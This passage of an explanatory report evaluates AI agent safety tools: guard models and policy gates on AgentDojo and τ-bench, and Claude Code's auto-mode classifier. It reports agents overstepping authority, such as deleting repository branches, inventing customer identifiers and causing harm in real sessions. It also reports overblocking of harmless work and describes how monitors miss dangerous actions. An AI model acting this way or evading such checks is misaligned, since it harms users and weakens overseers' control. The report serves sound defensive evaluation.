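Developers often test guard models, reviewer models trained to detect unsafe behaviour, on recordings. The guard reads either a complete run or a single proposed call and labels it safe or unsafe. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their own guard and several others in both ways, then put some of them in front of a working agent in AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions.

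| Guard | Correct on whole runs | Correct on single steps | Successful attacks, live | Harmless tasks completed, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25.1% | 89.7% |
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% | 1.2% | 90.7% |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 84.0% | 6.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (general-purpose model) | 70.5% | 79.3% | 12.3% | 93.0% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 76.4% | 60.8% | 18.1% | 85.3% |

ShieldAgent-THU ranked second of the four guards by accuracy on whole runs, but it stopped the fewest attacks in live use. Accuracy on single steps ranked the guards in the same order as their live results. This makes sense because a guard has to judge each call before it knows how the run will end. The evidence is limited, though, because it covers only four guards and one of the two single-step tests focuses on the same kind of attack as AgentDojo.

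The ranking changed in AgentHarm, which includes harmful requests from the user. ShieldAgent-THU had the best safety result, reducing the score for harmful behaviour from 22.8 to 1.3, but it did so by blocking so much that the agent completed only 18.7% of harmless tasks, down from 70.9%. StepGuard reduced the score to 3.4 and completion to 52.8%. StepGuard's results also varied between similar benchmarks. AgentDyn and AgentDojo both measure successful attacks, but 9.3% of attacks got past StepGuard in AgentDyn, almost eight times the share in AgentDojo.

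Accuracy can be misleading even within one test. Qwen3Guard, a filter for harmful text, labelled 71.1% of the steps in one test correctly but caught none of the unsafe ones. Most of the steps were safe, so a guard that labelled every step safe would score just as well.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the guards on 100 runs from an unrelated source, which people had inspected and labelled by what actually happened. StepGuard classified 82% of them correctly, close to its earlier result on whole runs. TS-Guard's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 56%, hardly better than guessing, since half of the runs were unsafe. A small independent test like this is more useful to a buyer than another large test made by the vendor.

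### Records of where the data came from

Buyers can tell that a test is independent only if someone recorded where its cases came from. NASA uses the term "pedigree" for the record of data from its source to its final form, and rates it from 0 to 4. At level 1, the developers know the sources of all significant data, and at level 4 they can trace every item to the real system. The reservations in τ-bench cannot reach level 4, because its designers generated them with the help of a language model.

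Tian and colleagues recorded the exact model versions and a hash of each data file, so others repeating the experiment can confirm they are using the same material. These records don't make the invented cases more realistic, so an airline that builds its own tests should also record which log each case came from and who changed it.

For a trained guard, the record has to include the training data, because a guard that has seen the test cases will score too well. Zheng and colleagues looked for overlap between StepGuard's training examples and the benchmarks. Few user requests matched closely, but many tool descriptions did. They then retrained an early version of the guard without the 186 examples (out of 3,000) whose tools most resembled those in the benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 79.2% to 80.9%, so the overlap probably hadn't inflated the results. A vendor can run the same check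 on its own guard, but a buyer would need access to the training data.

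## Measuring outcomes with and without the tool

Once the developers trust both the gate and the benchmark, they can run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the gate to measure whether it helps. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison on τ-bench family benchmarks, and their results seem to conflict. In one, the agent still rarely completed tasks without breaking a rule after the researchers added a reviewer model, and costs more than doubled. In the other, four gates raised an airline agent's success rate by 12 percentage points.

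### Changing only the tool

The gate has to be the only difference between the two sets of runs. Both sets need the same agent version, instructions, tasks, simulated customer and limit on conversation length. Reddy and colleagues ran both sets through the same code, in which the parts that handle gates do nothing if there is no gate. Developers who reach the agent through a vendor's API should also alternate runs with and without the gate, since the vendor may update the model during testing.

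One run per task is too few to compare outcomes with and without a tool. *LEANGUARD* ran each task once with a guard that only refused forbidden calls and once with a guard that also explained its refusals. For its largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, success fell from 75.9% to 71.2% when the guard gave explanations. But in 35 of the 43 tasks that the agent solved only with bare refusals, the explaining guard never refused anything, so the agent saw no explanations and the difference on those tasks must be chance.

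Tasks also vary greatly in difficulty, which is why developers should compare the two versions task by task. If $s_t$ is the share of runs of task *t* that succeed, the gate's effect on that task is

$$d_t = s_t^{\text{gate}} - s_t^{\text{none}}$$

and the overall effect is the average of $d_t$ over all tasks. For the margin of error, Reddy and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. A program draws 50 tasks at random from the benchmark's 50, allowing repeats, and averages their effects. It does this 20,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

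With five runs per task, the interval for their four airline gates ran from 4.0 to 21.2 points. They then repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task and got an interval of 4.1 to 21.3. Tripling the runs did not narrow the interval because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 tasks. Treating the 750 runs of each version as independent would have given an interval of about 7 to 17 points, which is far too narrow. Halving the interval's width would take about 200 tasks.

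A negative control is a comparison in which the tool should make no difference, so any difference in the results shows how large an effect chance or a mistake can produce. Reddy and colleagues ran two negative controls. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where their gate blocked nothing, the agent succeeded 52.5% of the time without the gate and 51.0% with it, so the 1.5-point difference is not evidence that the gate lowered success. The other control was τ²-bench's retail shop, where the functions already enforce the rules. Success dropped slightly there, and the bug in the gates probably caused most of the drop.

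### Safe and unsafe success

Because the τ-bench evaluator mostly checks the final database, a run can get full marks even if the agent broke a rule. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) found 17 runs in the retail shop where the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids. Of those runs, 13 got full marks.

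Developers can separate these cases by recording two facts about each run *i*. Let $R_i$ be 1 if the run completes its task and 0 otherwise, and let $V_i$ be 1 if at least one forbidden action took effect. Over *n* runs, the success rate (SR), safe success rate (SSR) and unsafe success rate (USR) are

$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad \text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i(1-V_i) \qquad \text{USR} = \text{SR} - \text{SSR}$$

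An attempt that the gate blocks does not count as a violation, because it never took effect.

A tool can block more forbidden calls without raising the safe success rate. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden call in 40 of 100 requests and gives up whenever a gate blocks it. Without the gate, the final database would be correct in 24 of those 40.

| | No gate | Gate that stops half | Gate that stops all |
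|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls blocked | 0 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Safe successes | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Unsafe successes | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Failures | 46 | 58 | 70 |

The stricter gate prevents every violation, which may be all the airline wants. But it doesn't get any more customers served properly, and the overall success rate falls from 54% to 30%.

Safe success rises only if the agent finds a permitted way forward after a block. Let *b* be the share of runs in which the gate rightly blocks a call, *r* the share of those that the agent then completes safely, and *w* the share of all runs that would have been safe successes but fail because of a wrongful block. If the gate stops every forbidden call and otherwise leaves the agent's behaviour alone, then

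$$\Delta\text{SSR} = b\,r - w$$

If *b* is 40%, the agent recovers a quarter of the time, and the gate spoils 2% of runs, safe success rises by 8 percentage points.

The result also depends on what counts as a violation. In a test of *NOMOS* by the company that built it, success in the retail shop fell slightly with the gate, from 52.4% to 50.2%. If every change to an order needs its own "yes" from the customer, safe success rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, safe success was 47.1% without the gate and barely changed with it. In the airline setting, safe success rose by at least 12 points under either reading. Developers should agree with the policy's owner on what counts as a violation before they see the results.

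Evaluators also need a separate set of rules to detect violations. If they used the gate's own rules, they would find no violations in runs with the gate, however many it missed. *NOMOS* scored runs with and without the gate against rules written by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop.

### The Verifier Tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a discouraging result from tests of two small open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, on the original τ-bench. Each model worked in three arrangements. In the simplest, it called functions directly. In the second, called Triad, the same model also planned each step and reviewed each proposed action, but the reviewer had no copy of the policy. The third, Triad-Safety, added the policy's procedural rules to the reviewer's instructions.

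If the reviewer rejected a proposal, the agent could revise it. After three rejections in one turn, the system accepted the last proposal automatically. The researchers ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times in each arrangement, for a total of 2,970 runs. An audit program then checked for three kinds of violation: changing data before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's agreement, and inventing identifiers.

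| Model and setting | Success, direct | Success, Triad-Safety | Safe success, direct | Safe success, Triad-Safety | Tokens, compared with direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

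Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and vendors usually charge by the token. The "tax" in the paper's title refers to the extra tokens. Safe success exceeded 5% in only one of the twelve combinations, GLM-4-9B with Triad in the airline setting, where it was 5.3%.

Safe success was already this low without the reviewer, between 0.0% and 2.6%, and Triad-Safety never lowered it. Dantas and colleagues list the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR", with very low certainty, but the study's results don't show a reduction and could hardly have shown one, since there was almost no safe success to lose.

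Sah and colleagues also report that the reviewer intercepted up to 94% of violations. They describe this figure both as a share of forbidden proposals and as a share of runs, but it has to be the share of proposals, because too few runs had an intervention. The exact figure, 94.1%, is for GPT-OSS-20B in the retail shop, where each arrangement had 345 runs. The researchers counted 157 interventions there with Triad-Safety (at most 46% of runs) and 188 with Triad (at most 54%). The highest count for any model and setting was 246 out of 345, or 71%.

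Much of the gap between 94% and almost no safe success comes from which actions the reviewer was instructed to stop. In one retail run without a reviewer, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up an account under the name John Doe and the postcode 12345. The audit program counts this as inventing an identifier. But the reviewer is instructed to approve any function that searches for data, because the agent needs such functions to identify the customer. According to the study's breakdown, GPT-OSS-20B invented identifiers in 93.7% of its retail runs, so at most 6.3% could have ended in a safe success, however well the reviewer handled everything else. Developers building this reviewer for a real shop should have noticed during conceptual validation that it had no rule against the most common hazard.

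The study's figures for recovery after a block, from 21% down to nearly zero, also need care because they come from different columns of the same table. The 21% is for rejections under general policy rules in the airline setting. In the shop setting, GPT-OSS-20B recovered from 17.4% of such rejections. The near-zero figure is for safety rejections in the shop, where GPT-OSS-20B recovered in none of three cases, so its true rate could be as high as 63%. In the airline setting, the same model recovered from 8 of 25 safety rejections.

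"Recovery" here also means only that the run eventually succeeded, safely or not. Runs with no reviewer rejections or function errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with a rejection but no function error. A rejection alone therefore made little difference to agents that usually failed anyway. Success fell to 7.7% in runs with both, perhaps because those tasks were the hardest.

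### Four gates on an airline agent

Reddy and colleagues obtained the encouraging result with four fixed rules. The rules block wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, cancellations that the policy forbids, and changes to a record that the agent hasn't read. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model, working on the corrected airline tasks of τ²-bench.

Without gates, the agent succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%). In 78% of the failures, the database was wrong although no function had reported an error. With gates, the agent succeeded in 105 of 250 runs (42.0%), an improvement of 12.4 percentage points. In the replication with 15 runs per task, the improvement was 12.3 points. The agent's estimated chance of succeeding five times in a row rose even more, from 8% to 26%.

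The four gates contributed unequally. The researchers counted a block as wrong if the benchmark's reference solution contained the blocked call. They also removed one gate at a time from a set of five, which included a gate for basic economy tickets that they left out of the main experiment.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Rightly blocked | Precision | Change in success after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
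| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Reading before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The baggage gate is unsuitable for use with customers because 40 of the 42 calls it blocked were part of the correct solution. Results improved overall, so this problem would have gone unnoticed if nobody had examined the gates separately.

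The last column is weaker evidence. Removing the passenger gate raised success by 4 points even though all nine of its blocks were right, which suggests that changes of this size are partly chance. The 2-point drop without the cancellation gate is therefore weak evidence that the gate helps. Better evidence is that it made half of all the blocks and none of them was wrong. However, a block counted as right in this table may have stopped a call that the policy permits but the reference solution doesn't need.

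### Tasks in which the gates blocked something

A gate can change the outcome of a run only if it blocks a call. So Reddy and colleagues checked their result by dividing the 50 tasks into 26 (52%) where the gates blocked at least one call and 24 where they blocked none.

| | Success without gates | Success with gates | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 tasks with a block | 18 of 130 (13.8%) | 43 of 130 (33.1%) | 19.2 points |
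| 24 tasks without a block | 56 of 120 (46.7%) | 62 of 120 (51.7%) | 5.0 points |

Weighting each improvement by its share of the tasks gives the overall figure:

$$0.52 \times 19.2 + 0.48 \times 5.0 \approx 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4$$

Tasks in which the gates blocked something account for 10 of the 12.4 points. The other 2.4 come from tasks without a block, so blocking can't have caused them, and the interval for those tasks, from −5.0 to 14.2 points, includes zero. A cautious developer would therefore claim about 10 points.

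Some of the 5 points may come from the way the researchers grouped the tasks. They counted a task as having no block only if the agent attempted nothing that the gates would stop in any of the five runs with gates. The runs without gates did not have to meet this condition, so they can include forbidden calls that ruined the outcome. This makes the runs with gates look better in that group even if the gates do nothing, and it makes the gates look slightly less useful in the other group. Developers can avoid the problem by sorting the tasks with one set of runs and measuring the effect with another. Reddy and colleagues' replication would have been suitable for this.

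The researchers also tried the gates on GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. Success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, a gain of 10.4 points with an interval from 0.4 to 20.8. All of the gain came from the 18 tasks with a block, where success rose from 33.3% to 66.7%. In the other 32 tasks, it fell by 2.5 points. Success also fell on three of the tasks with a block, so the gates probably did some harm too.

Reddy and colleagues call this result suggestive, because they did not repeat it. Palumbo and colleagues have since provided some support with FORGE, a system that applies several dozen airline rules written in the logic language Datalog. With FORGE, GPT-5.2's success rate in the same airline rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 78.5% to 86.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%, but FORGE blocked something in only two of its 50 tasks, so the model had almost nothing to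 gain.

### Why the two results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes. Sah and colleagues emphasise safe success, which rose slightly or stayed the same. Reddy and colleagues report only whether the final state was right. A forbidden cancellation makes the final state wrong, so a gate that blocks it can turn a failure into a success. Looking up an account under an invented name may not affect the final state, in which case blocking that call can't raise the success rate and may lower it. Some of the successes Reddy and colleagues report may be unsafe, because none of the four gates checks, for example, that the customer said "yes" before the agent changed a booking.

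How much a safety tool helps depends more on how often the agent breaks the rules than on the agent's general ability. Without any safety tool, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4-9B had similar success rates in the airline setting, although Sah and colleagues used the older tasks with the faulty answer keys. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested the same airline gate on two models in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* The gate raised the 235-billion-parameter model's success rate from 39% to 54%, but made no difference for the 35-billion-parameter model, which rarely violated the policy.

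An agent's ability does affect what happens after a block. With FORGE and three strong models, 52 of the 68 airline runs with a blocked call still succeeded (76%), as did 108 of the 131 shop runs (82%). Both rates are about 5 percentage points below the overall success rate for that setting. Sah and colleagues' much weaker models also did nearly as well after a rejection as in runs without problems. An agent's usual success rate may therefore be a reasonable first guess at how often it will recover. *LEANGUARD* reports recovery rates of only 5.5% to 9.1%, but these are the percentage of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly, and many refused actions should never be carried out.

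A model reviewer can perform about as well as a fixed rule. *NOMOS* reports that, in the same airline setting, the agent succeeded 47.2% of the time with a model reviewer and 47.6% with a gate that applies a fixed rule. With a locally run model as the reviewer, however, the agent's chance of succeeding five times in a row was 16%, compared with 32% with the gate. Sah and colleagues used the same small model that was making the mistakes as the reviewer. A model that accepts a customer's false booking time when it acts may well accept it again when it reviews the action, whereas a gate that reads the database does not depend on the model's judgment.

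The automatic acceptance after three rejections had little effect on the measured success rate, though it is a serious flaw in a safety tool because an agent can get a forbidden call through by repeating it. Only 28 runs reached that point, and only one of those succeeded. When the researchers counted all 28 as failures, the success rate in the one affected setting fell from 21.4% to 21.2%.

The turn limits of 15 for GPT-OSS-20B and 30 for GLM-4-9B don't explain much either. In a separate test in the shop setting, raising GPT-OSS-20B's limit from 15 to 30 turns increased success from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 added nothing. Safe success stayed near zero at every limit. The limit may matter more for GLM-4-9B, which works more slowly. After 15 turns in the airline setting, it had completed 20.7% of tasks with Triad-Safety. The paper gives both 17.3% and 22.0% for the same point without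 a reviewer, so it is unclear which arrangement had completed more tasks.

Both studies use simulated customers, so neither shows how an airline's own customers would fare. Sah and colleagues' results don't show how a capable reviewer would affect a capable agent's performance. Triad adds both a planner and a reviewer to the direct arrangement, so their comparison of the two can't separate the reviewer's effect from the planner's. Reddy and colleagues didn't test the simpler alternative of stating the rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions.

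Comparing runs with and without a gate can't separate the effect of a block from the effect of its message, since an agent may recover only because the gate explains what was wrong. *LEANGUARD* tested the two separately. Across five small and medium-sized models, the success rate was 72.7% without a guard, 68.9% with unexplained refusals and 70.9% with explained ones. Unexplained refusals lowered success by more than chance would explain. Adding explanations seemed to recover about half of the loss, but with one run per task, that recovery could be due to chance. Explanations probably take almost no effort to add, so a developer has little reason to leave them out.

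### The cost of blocking

The simplest drawbacks of safety tools are added time and expense, which differ widely between tools. FORGE's rules increased the average length of a run by less than 7% and its cost by less than 4%. Triad-Safety at least doubled the number of tokens, because a reviewer model needs its own calls to a language model and the tool's planner adds more.

Cost per run can mislead when the tool also changes how many runs end well. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that organise technical knowledge, divides the total cost, including that of failed runs, by the number of safe successes:

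$$\text{cost per safe success} = \frac{\sum_i \text{cost}_i}{\sum_i R_i(1-V_i)}$$

Dividing tokens by safe successes reverses the ranking in Sah and colleagues' figures for GLM-4-9B in the airline setting. Without a reviewer, the model used about 58,000 tokens per run and had one safe success in 150 runs, which is 8.7 million tokens per safe success. With the Triad-Safety reviewer, it used about 129,000 tokens per run but had seven safe successes, or 2.8 million tokens each. In the shop setting, a safe success took 3.7 million tokens with the reviewer and 2.0 million without it. With so few successes, one more or one fewer would change these figures a lot, so they do not justify adopting the reviewer.

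Lost work usually matters more than token use, and its extent depends on how closely legitimate requests resemble forbidden ones. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the *NOMOS* gate stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. Some customers ask the agent to pay a bill whose account number appears only in the bill. The gate cannot distinguish that number from one planted by an attacker, so it refuses both payments. In the worst of AgentDojo's four task groups, the gate reduced the completion of harmless tasks by 76 percentage points.

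A tool can also look safe because the agent can do very little. In tests on seven of the 14 fields in a security benchmark, *LEANGUARD* reduced the success of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the researchers had given the agent read-only permission, and its completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telephone support was the fairer test of the guard because harmless tasks there rarely required any changes. Completion stayed at about 75%, and the guard still stopped nearly all the attacks.

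Developers should check that the rules leave some way to complete a task before counting its failure against the tool. *Permission Denied* (2026) did this for coding agents working under strict security settings and found that seven of the benchmark's 89 tasks had no permitted solution. Across all 89 tasks, the settings reduced success by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent. On the 82 tasks that were still solvable, the loss was 2.4 to 13.5 points. The first range measures how much work a company gives up by adopting the rules, while the second measures how much worse its agent does on tasks the rules still allow it to complete.

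The airline allowed its refund gate to lower the share of eligible customers who get refunds by at most one percentage point. Comparing success rates with and without the gate is a very inefficient way to test this. If the agent serves 90% of eligible customers correctly without the gate, chance variation means the airline would need about 4,900 requests with the gate and 4,900 without it. Even then, it could rule out a loss of more than one point only if the two observed rates were equal.

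Counting blocks takes much less work. Unless the gate slows the agent down or crashes, it can prevent an eligible customer from getting a refund only by blocking a call. The airline can run the agent with the gate on 299 different requests from eligible customers and count the runs in which the gate blocks anything. If the gate blocks nothing, the airline can be 95% confident that it interferes with fewer than 1% of such requests, and so prevents refunds on fewer than 1% of them. If the gate does block a call, somebody should read the conversation, because the agent may have been about to cancel the wrong booking.

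## Measuring effects after deployment

If the refund gate passes these tests and the airline switches it on for real customers, the airline can measure how often its agent attempts a forbidden refund in practice. The benchmark could not measure this because its designers decided how many simulated customers would lie. The airline can also see how people react to the gate. Customers who are turned away may phone instead, and staff who trust the gate may stop reading the refund reports. The gate's benefit also depends on what it replaces, which could be a careful supervisor or no check at all.

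The best evidence on the effects of safety tools after deployment comes from coding agents. Anthropic and OpenAI both let a reviewer model handle most of the approval prompts that developers used to answer, and both have published some of the results.

### Ways to introduce a tool

The airline can start by running the gate silently. The gate evaluates every cancellation and records its verdict, while staff keep approving refunds as before. False alarms are easy to count because a reviewer only has to read the calls the gate would have blocked. Misses are much harder to count because they are among the calls it would have allowed. If 1 call in 10,000 is dangerous and the gate misses a fifth of those, a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 allowed calls to find one miss. Silent running also can't show what the agent or the customer does after a block.

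In a staged rollout, the airline switches the gate on for 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone, and stops if complaints or blocked calls exceed a limit it set beforehand. This catches obvious faults while they affect few people, but it is unlikely to catch rare ones. The first users are often volunteers or the company's own staff, who may behave differently from other customers. If the airline compares March without the gate to April with it, the difference also reflects anything else that changed in April, such as a new model inside the agent.

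Random assignment avoids that last problem. The airline randomly assigns each customer to an agent with or without the gate, so that on average the groups differ only in the gate. It should assign customers rather than individual calls, because a customer whose request the gate blocks may try again and land in the other group. It should also compare the groups as originally assigned, even if staff switch the gate off for some customers, because those customers are probably unusual.

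Random assignment needs enough harmful events to compare. If a share $p_0$ of calls does harm without the tool and $p_1$ with it, and calls are independent, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level takes about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

calls in each group. Reducing forbidden refunds from 2% of refund calls to 0.2% takes only about 520 per group. For a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 calls, and a tool that stops 83% of cases, the number is about 130,000. The airline may also be unwilling to leave half its customers' refunds unprotected. It can then give every department the gate in the end but choose the order at random, which researchers call a stepped-wedge design.

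Counting incidents is the easiest method, but also the weakest. The count includes only harm that people notice and report, and turning it into a rate requires knowing how often people used the agent. A tool that keeps better logs can even raise the count by revealing harm that nobody noticed before.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, gives most of these decisions to a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for a proposed action. Read-only tools and anything the user's rules permit run without a check. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the check, because the user can review and undo them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

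The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs, so the agent can't argue for its action and text planted on a web page doesn't reach the classifier. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system involves the user again.

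Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of cases:

| Cases | Number | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Acceptable calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

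An agent takes an overeager action when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one incident, an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository because it misinterpreted an instruction.

The 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is the most relevant of the three for somebody who wants to know what gets through, but it is also the least certain. With 52 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. They are also not an independent test, because Anthropic used them to tune the first stage and to choose which parts of the conversation the classifier should receive. The 5.7% has a much narrower interval, from 4.4% to 7.3%, but it was measured on attacks that Anthropic generated, all of one kind.

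In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the repository's history.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has also tested auto mode. It inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the miss rate across all attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Apollo had kept secret, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The result on the secret attacks is better evidence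 because Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to fit attacks it had never seen.

A test by Trajectory Labs is weaker evidence of auto mode's effect, despite its more impressive result. None of its 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with all permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

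### How many blocks are right

A false positive rate of 0.4% sounds negligible next to a miss rate of 17%. Which error produces more events depends on the base rate, the share of actions that are dangerous in the first place. With a base rate π, a false positive rate α and a false negative rate β, the number of false blocks for each true one is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,\alpha}{\pi\,(1-\beta)}$$

Nobody has published the base rate of dangerous calls in Claude Code. If it is 1 in 10,000, then among 10,000 reviewed calls the classifier would block about 40 of the 9,999 harmless ones (0.4%) and would have an 83% chance of blocking the dangerous one. That is about 48 false blocks for each correct one, or a precision of about 2%.

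| Dangerous calls | True blocks per 10,000 calls | False blocks per 10,000 calls | False blocks per true block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.083 | 40 | 482 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.83 | 40 | 48 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 | 40 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 40 | 0.5 |

The uncertainty about the miss rate has little effect on the ratio. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the ratio stays between 44 and 57 for miss rates from 9% to 30%, whereas a tenfold change in the base rate changes it about tenfold. A buyer who wants to know whether blocks will usually be right should therefore put more effort into estimating the base rate than into refining the miss rate.

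By the cost calculation for the refund gate, a classifier that makes 48 false blocks for every dangerous action it stops is still worth using if a dangerous action does more than 48 times as much harm as a false block. In auto mode, a false block usually leads to one retry, and deleting a production database does far more harm than 48 retries. The same ratio would be unacceptable if each block interrupted a person, who would soon learn that the warnings are nearly always wrong.

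The calculation also helps in interpreting vendors' success stories. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, have had at least one block since mid-May 2026, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". False blocks alone could produce that figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one false block, so Gusto could see the same result if its sessions were about that long and contained nothing dangerous. Someone would have to read the blocked calls to determine whether any were dangerous.

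### Approval habits

Whether auto mode improves safety depends on what users did before using it. In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they do read some of what they are shown.

Users' settings are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, since most commands are harmless and a perfectly attentive person would approve nearly all of them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. For 5% of users the rule covered every command, and another 43% had allowed a whole programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched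 off entirely. Those sessions had no checks for auto mode to replace, so almost any classifier would be an improvement.

For the remaining sessions, the alternative to auto mode is a person reading permission prompts. To test how well people do this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

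| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, the testers caught only 6. Adding them as a second check would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

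The gap is too large to be chance, but the 13.6% probably understates how careful developers are with their own work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and approving a destructive command in a disposable environment is fairly reasonable. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after a scare. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch than a plausible action that slightly exceeds the user's request. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so interpreting the 89% also requires a false positive rate from another source.

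Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The August study is consistent with this, but it suggests that few people review every action that carefully after the fiftieth prompt. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

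This comes closer to measuring an outcome than any error rate does, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 sessions with manual approval and 300 of 10,000 in auto mode, the reported percentages would correspond to about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode, which would reverse the result. These flagging rates are invented, and the real ones may well be equal, but the comparison can't be interpreted without knowing them.

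Users also chose their own mode at the time. Those who opted into a new safety feature may have been more careful, or may have given the agent longer and riskier tasks. Anthropic found that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but there too, the most active developers may have adopted it first.

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, while large companies still had to switch it on. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions. The staggered rollout made a better comparison possible. Anthropic could measure the change in harm across all sessions on those plans, then subtract the change over the same weeks among companies that still had the old default. This method would assume that the two groups would otherwise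 have followed the same trend, but the result would not depend on who volunteered to use auto mode.

### The stress test

The first independent evaluation of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found very different results. It used AmPermBench, 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services and delete old files. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves open which objects the agent may touch or how much damage is acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority (interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

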